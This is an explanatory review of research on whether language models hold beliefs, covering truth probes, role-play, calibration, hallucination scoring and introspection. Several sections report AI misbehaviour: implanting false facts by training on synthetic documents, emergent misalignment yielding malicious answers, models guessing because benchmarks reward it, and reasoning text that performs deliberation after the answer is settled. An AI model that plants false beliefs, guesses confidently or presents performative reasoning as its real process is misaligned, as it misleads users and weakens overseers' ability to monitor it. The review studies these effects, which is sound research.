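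People give way under pressure too. Xu and colleagues based part of their test on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. Many went along with the group. A single dissenter made it easier for Asch's participants to resist, and a single agent with the right answer similarly helped the models. Framing also affects people. An operation sounds safer if the surgeon says that 90 percent of patients survive than if she says that 10 percent die, though the two statements are equivalent.

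We don't conclude from these experiments that people have no beliefs, so occasional failures of the same kind are weak evidence that models have none. Giving way can even be reasonable. Someone who vaguely remembers the officers of a mathematical union should listen when several colleagues name another person. It would be much odder to stop accepting that Surat is in India after reading a list of made-up cities. Capable models may do better on this sort of test than the small ones in P-StaT, since Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models answered differently framed questions fairly consistently.

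### Does a model believe what its character says?

An actor playing Charles Darwin can deny all knowledge of DNA without forgetting what it is. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model can likewise play a character without taking on the character's views. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of various eras, and compared two kinds of false statement: those the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and those on the same topics that the character would also have rejected. If a probe began classifying both kinds as true, the model would only have become worse at recognizing falsehoods. If it did so only for the first kind, the model would have taken on some of the character's views.

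A prompt describing the character was enough to make the model answer every question about its identity in character, but its representation of truth hardly changed. Further training on 300 in-character answers did not change that representation much either. Sturgeon and colleagues scaled the probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. After this training, false beliefs from the character's era scored 0.43, only 0.05 more than before, while claims accepted both then and now scored 0.86.

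They also wrote a false claim into the model's side of a conversation and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The results for three kinds of training were:

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
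| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training is a more thorough method that also trains a model on a character's worldview and self-descriptions. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The emergent misalignment row uses different false claims, and its shift of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them.

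After the lighter training, the model often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character. It defended 14 percent of the era's false beliefs but only 0.5 percent of the false claims that the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes what a model says much more than what it represents as true, whereas deeper character training begins to change both. After Open Character Training, for instance, the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

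Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly measure how plausible a claim sounds. Its scores were still related to behaviour, as the model defended about 7 percent of claims with fairly low scores and 27 percent of those with fairly high scores. For a user, a character's confident statement about the aether is poor evidence of what the model represents about light.

### Facts that training implants

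Researchers can implant a false fact in a model by writing thousands of documents that take it for granted and then training the model on them, much as a wrong textbook can leave a person with a false belief for decades. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared this method with persuasive prompts and with direct edits to the weights.

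They tested how deeply the model believed each fact in three ways:

- whether it used the fact in related tasks, for example by writing a program for a smart oven after learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F;
- whether it kept to the fact when they told it that its training had included something false, or when another model argued against the fact for four turns;
- whether its activations for the fact resembled those for true statements.

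Direct edits performed poorly on all the tests. Prompted facts influenced related tasks, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. Facts from documents usually influenced related tasks and withstood challenge, and the model sometimes tried to persuade its opponent of them. Longer reasoning did little to correct the model. In one case, Qwen3-32B noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

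The model retained plausible claims much better than implausible ones. It had trouble keeping claims that contradict basic science, such as a law that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. It used this law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. This is more like knowing a rule for an exam than having a settled belief.

Standard truth probes classed most of the claims implanted through artificial documents as true, along with most claims given in a prompt, even though the model abandoned the prompted ones so easily. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes, on a smaller model, to find any direction in its activations that distinguished implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all the made-up events dated after the model's original training data ended and three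 of the five plausible events from before that date. The probes may have picked up traces of the artificial documents' unusual style, so the model doesn't necessarily doubt a claim that they identify as false.

The result for prompts may help explain why Lampinen and colleagues saw a probe reverse while Sturgeon and colleagues saw little movement. Slocum and colleagues used the most convincing of 20 prompts, each arguing that a fact was true. Sturgeon and colleagues asked the same model to play someone who accepted it. A model may represent a claim as true when it is given arguments for the claim, but not when the claim is attributed to a character. The plainly labelled science-fiction story fits this explanation. The studies also used different probes and questions, so nobody can be sure of the explanation without testing it directly.

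Training can change how a model treats its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B on documents about ten thousand false facts, and put each fact in a marked part of the prompt before its documents. They then prompted the model with false facts it had not seen in training. On simple questions, it used these facts as its own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt, 86 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the original model. Its activations showed no sign that it marked the facts as false. However, it abandoned them more readily under pressure than a model trained on documents about one particular fact. Sutradhar and Roger say the model "believes" a fact only in the sense that it behaves as if it does.

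If training changes a model's beliefs, that doesn't show that it never had any, since people's beliefs change too. False facts implanted through training show that a model's belief can be stable and still be wrong. So if a chatbot keeps its answer when a user objects, the user can't tell from that alone whether the answer is well supported or a firmly learned mistake.

### Who would hold the belief?

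One set of weights can answer thousands of users at once. In one conversation it can explain that there is no luminiferous aether, and in another, playing Darwin, it can explain how the aether carries light. It is not obvious what, if anything, has a belief about the aether in this case.

Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity that lasts as long as a thread of conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the reasons for not attributing them to the model or the hardware instead. The model is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much across conversations for one coherent set of beliefs to explain it. The hardware doesn't match up with individual conversations, because a data centre in New York may process one message and another in Texas the next, while a single chip may be handling many conversations.

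Beckmann and Butlin agree that a single conversation is a better candidate for the believer than the model or the hardware, but they think the believer changes if the company switches models partway through. A model stores the results of processing each token and uses them for later ones. By the 101st token, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 of these stored results (8 attention units × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens). A new model cannot use them, so it has to compute its own from the transcript. If the switch came halfway through a rhyming line, the old model's plan to end on "rabbit" would be lost, and the new model might choose "habit". On Chalmers's view, the same entity would continue because the conversation does.

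The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation in the required sense, because he thinks little besides the transcript connects one step with the next. Beckmann and Butlin cite the stored results in response.

They also take seriously the idea that the believer is a persona, a stable character with recognizable beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that developers train. This idea helps explain what happens when a user tricks a chatbot into abandoning its usual behaviour. If the chatbot switches personas halfway through a conversation, the conversation as a whole has no single coherent set of beliefs, but each persona may have one. A persona could exist within one conversation or across all the conversations in which the model adopts it.

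Beckmann and Butlin cite Lampinen and colleagues' work as evidence that even a model's representation of truth depends on its persona. Sturgeon and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't depend on every role the model plays. When a prompt tells the model to play Darwin, its representation of the aether barely changes. The prompted Darwin is therefore a poor candidate for having beliefs separate from the model's, and a character that developers have trained in depth is a better one.

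"AI models have no beliefs" could therefore be true of the weights but false of the assistant in a given conversation, although few people would make that distinction when they heard it. A user who talks a chatbot out of a correct answer changes that conversation but not the weights, so the next person to ask will probably still get the correct answer.

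## Does what a model says match what it represents?

A model can give a wrong answer even though its activations carry the right one. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model 1,200 logic questions, half of which had the correct answer NO. The model answered YES every time, yet a probe trained on its activations told the two halves apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.96. Other wrong answers match what the model represents, and in some cases the model has no settled representation of the answer. These distinctions concern belief as representation, while whether a model acts on its stated confidence concerns belief as interpretation. Both questions can be answered without deciding whether the model has conscious convictions.

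### Three kinds of wrong answer

In the logic experiment, the activations of the model, Qwen3-0.6B, distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones, but its replies did not. In such cases, a user may get a better answer by asking differently. When Villuri and colleagues first showed the model four worked examples, it got 81 percent of the questions right, up from 50 percent.

A learned mistake is a falsehood that the model represents as true and repeats, like the 450°F baking temperature that Slocum and colleagues implanted in a model. Asking again is little use, because the model will probably give the same temperature and may defend it. To catch the mistake, the user needs an outside source, such as a cookbook.

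When a model guesses, it states an answer without having a settled one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A user who saw only "15 June" would have no reason to suspect a guess, but asking again in a new conversation would probably produce a different date.

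Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sorted errors by having models with 7 or 8 billion weights answer each trivia question 30 times. Sometimes a model gave the same wrong answer in at least half the attempts, sometimes a right and a wrong answer came up about equally often, and sometimes it gave more than ten different answers. The last pattern looks like guessing. But a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer could be misreporting what it represents or repeating a learned mistake, and we can't tell which from its replies alone.

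### Does the right answer exist inside the model?

The early evidence for misreported answers came from probes, such as Azaria and Mitchell's, that were more accurate than the models' own outputs. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) examined why outputs and probes disagree, and found that in many cases the model's output was uncertain and the probe was more accurate on close calls. Cases where the output was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right were rare on all but one dataset.

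Part of a probe's lead over the model's own answers may also come from its labelled training examples, which teach it the exact task that researchers will test. The model usually has to answer without such training. *Cognitive Dissonance* tested this by training the models to answer on labelled examples too, and their answers then beat the probes on two of three datasets.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) tried to use the internal information instead of only reading it. The method uses labelled questions and answers to find directions associated with correct answers in the activations of LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, then shifts the activations along those directions while the model writes. If this makes answers more truthful, the model wasn't fully using information it had already computed. However, Ying and colleagues' steering results show that not every truth direction has this effect.

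Orgad and colleagues got stronger results by reading activations at the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, their probe for Mistral-7b-instruct detected errors with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best method that used only the output probabilities. They then used the probe to choose among 30 answers the model gave to each question. When the model was usually wrong but had produced the right answer at least once, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. It added little when the model was usually right.

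The probe was most useful where the model showed no preference for the right answer. But when Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one kind of task and tested it on another, it rarely did better than the output probabilities. They concluded that models encode whether an answer is right in several ways, each specific to a skill.

### How much is hidden

Villuri and colleagues measured how far the right verdict gets through a model before it is lost. The model read some premises and a candidate conclusion, then answered in one word whether the conclusion followed. The invalid conclusions differed from the valid ones by a single change of meaning, such as swapping "application" and "module" but otherwise using the same words.

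They compared the answers and the probe with a third quantity, the margin, which is the model's output score for YES minus its score for NO. When the model has to choose, it answers YES if the margin is above zero. Suppose, using two invented numbers, that the margin is 3.6 for a valid conclusion and 2.3 for an invalid one. The model answers YES to both, although the margin is larger for the valid one. If it answered YES only when the margin exceeded 2.93, it would get both right.

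That is roughly what happened in Qwen3-0.6B. Every margin was above zero, but the valid conclusions tended to have higher ones. Moving the threshold to about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent on types of argument that the researchers had not used to set it. Setting the threshold at the middle margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, worked just as well. So labels cannot explain this improvement, as they might explain a probe's. For three sizes of Qwen3, the results were:

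| Measure | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when replying freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct with the adjusted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest. Most of what looked like hidden knowledge was therefore already in the output scores, but a badly placed threshold kept it from showing in the answers. When replying freely, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion-parameter model for a different reason: 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.

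This result also bears on whether the internal state is a belief. A probe's success alone doesn't show that the model uses the information, as *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) also stresses. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, the information reached the output scores, so later computation preserved it, but it never changed the answer. Such a state only weakly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use.

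The probe's 0.96 also needs careful interpretation, because a probe could distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.82 even without the premises. Some false conclusions sound implausible by themselves. Where the two versions used the same words in different roles, the AUROC fell to 0.59 without the premises but reached 0.92 with them. So the model checked conclusions against the premises to some extent, at least in those cases.

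In a second task, an ant follows directions on a grid and the model judges a claim about where the ant ends up. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On routes of four to six moves, the probe scored only 0.58, so there was little evidence that the model had worked out the ant's position. A model that always answers YES may therefore represent the right answer internally in one task but not in another.

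Villuri and colleagues also doubt some of the evidence from answers that models write freely. When models wrote their own logical conclusions, ten visible features, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did, because many wrong answers were fragments. The trivia answers that Orgad and colleagues studied may not have this weakness, but no one should conclude that a probe has found hidden knowledge until it predicts correctness better than such simple features do.

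A test without probes supports the view that models often fail to use information they have. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates in questions about scientists, and separately asked for the two facts that decided each choice. One setting of Claude got both facts right for 76 percent of the questions, yet still chose wrongly on 19 percent of those. These cases made up 61 percent of all its wrong choices, while cases where it got both facts wrong made up at most 5.5 percent. For a hard comparison, a user could therefore ask for the deciding facts one at a time and compare them.

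### Why training rewards guessing

The developers who train models on text don't mark the statements in it as true or false. Kalai and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, show that such training would produce some errors even if every statement in the text were true. They compare writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid, on a test where half the statements are valid and half are errors. Under their assumptions:

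error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in judging

If a model would misjudge 10 percent of the statements, at least about 20 percent of what it writes will contain errors. A model can learn to judge spelling almost perfectly because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model has no way to work out which of 365 dates is right for a person if the date wasn't in its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

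Later training could teach the model to reply "I don't know" instead, but the usual tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it scores better on average than "I don't know". Developers who tune models to do well on these tests therefore reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how the main tests are scored. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost nine, a model's expected score for answering would be p − 9(1 − p), where p is its probability of being right. This is positive only when p is above 0.9, so guessing at birthdays would no longer raise its expected score.

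The accompanying article, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

Counting only right answers would rank o4-mini slightly above gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini was wrong almost three times as often. Of the questions each model chose to answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46 percent right and o4-mini got 24 percent. Neither is good enough to trust without checking, but gpt-5-thinking-mini would mislead a user far less often.

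The table also suggests that gpt-5-thinking-mini skipped mainly questions it would have got wrong. It skipped about half of the questions and still got 22 percent of the total right. If o4-mini had skipped half at random, its share of right answers would have fallen to about 12 percent. This is only indirect evidence, because the two models may know different things.

### What the press made of it

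The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* told readers that language models have "no concept of what's true or false", because they learn to predict likely words. On this account, they can produce convincing wrong answers as easily as correct ones.

Kalai and colleagues write that pretraining supplies no labels for truth. This claim describes the training data, not what the finished model represents. In surveying earlier research, they note that activations carry signals about factual accuracy. They also reject the idea that predicting the next word is the root cause of hallucination. They argue that it is statistically no more significant than the fact that people produce one word at a time, and their result applies to any system fitted closely to a body of text.

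The headline is misleading too. OpenAI calls "hallucinations are inevitable" a misconception, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. OpenAI does consider perfect accuracy impossible, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find. The Decoder explains that current tests reward guessing and that models could learn to admit uncertainty. But a reader who remembered only the headline and the phrase about truth would conclude that every answer is equally suspect, which the SimpleQA results contradict.

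### Is the answer settled before the reasoning ends?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user might take this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) tested whether the text is such a record. The study used two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and tried to predict each model's final answer partway through its reasoning in three ways: with a probe on the model's activations, with a prompt that forced the model to answer at once, and with a second AI model that was given only the text written so far.

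On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the text revealed an answer. For example, when asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe gave the same option a probability of more than 90 percent throughout. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative, because it reads like deliberation even though the answer is already settled.

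The researchers compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and found that the two rates were closer on harder questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so on GPQA-Diamond the text and the internal state developed together. The difference between benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

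Changes of mind in the text usually seem to be real. In a question about Python, the probe first indicated an answer that fits Python 2, then shifted when the model wrote that the question was about Python 3. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked or reconsidered about twice as often per step in responses where the probe's confidence did not stay high throughout as in those where it did, though some apparent second thoughts also occurred in the latter. Boppana and colleagues found no general rule for whether the internal shift comes before or after the words.

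Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured the same thing without training a probe to define it. They asked Qwen3-4B questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write several lines before its verdict. At each point they calculated:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

P is the probability that the model would continue with that verdict. A δ of 2 means that "yes" has about 88 percent of the probability shared by the two verdicts. The answer counted as settled once the eventual verdict led by at least this much and stayed ahead from then on. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, which was about 37 to 54 tokens into the response.

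A settled answer can still be wrong. On one task the model was right only 84 percent of the time, and eight of its wrong answers were settled an average of 19 tokens early. Zhang and colleagues also warn that δ depends on the words chosen for the verdict and does not measure belief in general. Changing activations to shift δ did not reliably change the answer the model then wrote.

Some evidence suggests that models settle on their answers later. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* describes tests of Gemma-3 27B on 500 difficult two-option questions. Simple linear probes performed near chance until about the last 40 tokens of the model's reasoning, which averaged 260 tokens. The model may have worked out its answers late, or the probes may have missed an earlier signal. The second explanation is plausible because simple linear probes also failed on the models Boppana and colleagues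 tested, while probes that combined activations from many tokens succeeded.

A long, hesitant explanation doesn't show that the model was uncertain. On an easy question, its answer may have been set, right or wrong, before it wrote the first line.

### When actions contradict stated confidence

If someone says rain is very likely but leaves their umbrella at home, we wonder whether they believe what they said. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) looked for similar mismatches in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They took each model's confidence from the number it gave or from its output probabilities, then tested its behaviour in three ways.

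In the first test, models bet on future events at given odds. A model that gives an event a 70 percent chance should bet on it if the market odds imply 50 percent. No model bet in line with its own confidence more than 79 percent of the time, and some bet against it more often than not. GPT-4o and both Gemini models had bet perfectly on a fair coin, so arithmetic doesn't explain their errors.

In the second test, models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if unsure. Most searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but some combinations of model and measure showed almost no connection. In the third, the researchers told the model that its answer was wrong. A model acting on its confidence would give up low-confidence answers and defend high-confidence ones, and the models did this only moderately well. Better-calibrated models were barely more consistent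 across the tests.

*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) also finds that, in games with hidden information, models' moves don't always match their stated beliefs. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often state their uncertainty accurately but keep answering even when errors carry severe penalties. Kalai and colleagues' remedy of announcing a penalty may therefore not be enough unless training also teaches models to act on it.

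Despite an apparent conflict, these results can be consistent with those of Smolin and Wilder, who could predict capable models' decisions from a single degree of belief. Decisions can be predictable without following the stated rule. Suppose a model is told to order a test whenever the risk of disease exceeds one third, but does so only above one half. Its decisions still depend on the probability it assigns to the disease, but they contradict its instructions when that probability is between one third and one half. Smolin and Wilder found mismatches of this general kind, and suggest that even weaker models have degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of the probabilities those models state.

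In the interpretive sense of belief, a mismatch between a model's words and actions doesn't show that it has no beliefs, but it does make the model's stated confidence a poor guide to what it will do next. Someone who wants a medicine dose checked is better off telling the assistant to look it up, because the assistant may not search on its own even when it would rate its answer as doubtful.

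## Can a model report its own internal states?

Language models can sometimes report their own internal states, but not reliably enough for a user to trust such a report without other evidence. In the best-known experiment, a researcher altered a model's activations, and the model detected and identified the change in about one trial in five. Several other apparent successes have simpler explanations. These experiments concern belief as representation, because they test whether a model can report an internal state. None tests whether the model experiences anything, so they have no bearing on conscious conviction.

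### More than a correct self-description

A chatbot that writes "I am a language model" is right, but it would write this without any access to its own workings, because its developers trained it to. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore sets four conditions for introspection:

- The model describes its state accurately.
- The state causes the description, so a different state would have led to a different one.
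- The cause runs inside the model. If a model reads its own strange replies and concludes that someone has tampered with it, it is doing what any reader could do.
- The model registers the state before describing it. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model to output "love", and it writes "I am thinking about love". The word may simply have come out at the first opportunity.

Lindsey concedes that his experiments test the last condition only indirectly.

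Another approach is to compare the model with an outsider. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, count a fact about a model as introspective if the model reports it correctly and a stronger model, given the same training data, does not. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this advantage privileged access and argue that it isn't enough for introspection. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. An internal state would cause the message, and the message would be accurate, but the program wouldn't represent that state as a state. Singh and colleagues require evidence of such a representation, which is a demanding standard, but they accept that models could more easily meet weaker notions of introspection.

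### How sure is the model of its answer?

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer and then judge the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they knew the answer. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. The trained predictions generalized only partly to new kinds of task, where they were less well calibrated.

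More recent models vary widely, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues found in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). They gave 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100 percent. A quarter of the questions were unknowable for practical purposes, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. They scored the results with the Brier score:

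score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90 percent confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25 percent can expect 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Some of the results were:

| Who answered | Brier score |
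|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing, always stating 25 percent | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worse than several older models, so newer models aren't always better calibrated. Within each generation of a model family, the larger model scored better.

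The near tie between the best models and the human volunteer is less impressive than it looks, because the Brier score also depends on how many answers are correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7 percent of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7 percent confidence every time, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173, or about 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by only about 0.04. The volunteer answered 70.5 percent correctly, which gives 0.208 by the same calculation, and improved on that by about 0.10. The volunteer seems to have been much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though one person with internet access and a minute per question is a very small sample.

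The model would also have been perfectly calibrated if it had stated 82.7 percent confidence every time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point for the general case. With the same number on every answer, the user would learn how accurate the model is overall, but not which answers to check. To be useful, stated confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

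Small models often fail to report their confidence accurately. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of such models, found that their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with 3 to 9 billion weights reported near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they were right.

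### Where a stated confidence comes from

Even good calibration doesn't establish introspection, since an outsider can often judge how hard a question is, and anyone can see that the kiosk question calls for a guess. A better test is whether a model predicts its own knowledge more accurately than another model can. Kadavath and colleagues ran a version of this test, and Binder and colleagues describe the results as mixed but generally positive.

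Researchers can also look for the internal source of a model's stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in models' activations that gave a well-calibrated estimate of how likely an answer was to be right. Stated confidence lay along a different direction, nearly at right angles to the first (cosine similarity below 0.04). So the models had a good internal estimate of their accuracy, but their stated confidence largely didn't reflect it. Steering stated confidence to match the internal estimate made it much better calibrated.

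A model's stated confidence still has an internal source. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes research in which models computed a confidence while answering, stored it near the answer, and retrieved it when asked. The stored state explained variation in stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer's words did not. A stated confidence can therefore reflect a real internal state even if it isn't the model's best available estimate.

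Asking a model how it arrived at its stated confidence produces another self-report. In *Talking about truth with ChatGPT* (Freiberger, 2025), ChatGPT said it was 99 percent confident that Malabo was the capital of Equatorial Guinea, and explained its remaining doubt by saying that the country was moving its capital. It then told Freiberger that the figure was an estimate based on reasoning, not a readout of internal probabilities. This explanation may be correct, but it needs the same kind of checking as the original figure.

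A single percentage also leaves out which other answers the model might have given. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can summarise their possible answers in a reply such as "probably Paris, but possibly Marseille". They drew 50 answers to each question from the model, then drew one more and blanked out a word in it. A second model guessed the missing word, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. A summary was rated better the more closely the two sets of guesses agreed.

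Models that summarised their possible answers in one go did no better overall than models that just gave their usual answer. Reasoning about the options first didn't help. On 36 percent of the questions, Qwen2.5 72B listed several possibilities after such reasoning even though its sampled answers all agreed. Drawing 10 or 20 answers and having the same model summarise them did help. For Qwen2.5 72B, the average error score was 91 for the usual answer, 94 for a summary written in one go and 84 for a summary of 20 samples. An outsider who collects a model's answers can therefore describe their spread better than the model can when asked directly, which is the reverse of privileged access.

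### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

Binder and colleagues asked models about their own hypothetical behaviour. In one question, they gave a model the opening "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of the word it would write next. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Because the question asked for a property of the next word, the model couldn't answer by just continuing the text.

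Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common response would. The researchers then trained each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of question. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. To check whether another model could do as well, they trained GPT-4o on the behaviour of Llama 3.1 70B, and Llama on GPT-4o's. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 percent of the time, compared with GPT-4o's 49.4 percent on itself. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the difference can't be simply that one model was better at prediction.

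In a further test, the researchers trained GPT-4o on answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed GPT-4o's behaviour on other questions, but they did not tell it what had changed. GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time.

The advantage disappeared on some questions that matter more to users. Models could not predict the length of a long reply or the tone of a film review they would write. After training, Llama was 74.5 percent accurate at predicting whether it would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o was 76.5 percent accurate at predicting this about Llama. Binder and colleagues suspect that models succeed on short answers by running the hypothetical question internally and then reading off the second letter of the answer. Singh and colleagues accept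 that this would be privileged access, but do not accept that it requires the model to represent its own states. A person can likewise find out how they would finish a sentence by finishing it silently.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that GPT-4o and Llama are very different models. A model that predicts its own choices better than a very different model does may be introspecting, or it may have an advantage only because the other model is less like it. A fairer comparison is with a nearly identical model, so Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

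They measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways, using pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. The direct measure compares the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences:

Δdirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The other measure comes from questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model can introspect, its answers should correlate more strongly with its own Δdirect than with a twin's. Once the researchers accounted for how similar the models were, the answers did not. Even within one model, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25. The researchers also found no special access in a second experiment on choosing the next word, which used 1,000 items from each of four sets of text.

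The models mostly answered both kinds of question well, so they had not misunderstood the questions. They seem to answer questions about grammar using general knowledge of English rather than the probabilities they use for writing. This finding is compatible with that of Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues did no training and tested different abilities. They also acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better. But their twin test shows that outperforming a dissimilar model is weak evidence of introspection. This objection is weaker against the experiment with Claude's answers, which didn't depend on a comparison with another model.

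### Noticing an inserted concept

Lindsey tested this more directly by putting a known state into Claude models and asking about it. He found the pattern for a word such as "bread" by recording a model's activations in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about.

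A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, reported an injection before first mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model could otherwise infer the injection from noticing that it had written about bread, for example. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. It never claimed an injection in 100 trials without one. The injected patterns didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they hadn't just made it more agreeable.

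In the other 80 percent of trials, the model usually denied that anything had happened. After an injection of "ocean", it once wrote that it detected no injected thought and that "the ocean remains calm". Even so, the injected pattern had affected its wording. Details in the successful replies are also doubtful. For example, the model described an injected concept as feeling intrusive, but the experiment could not confirm that feeling.

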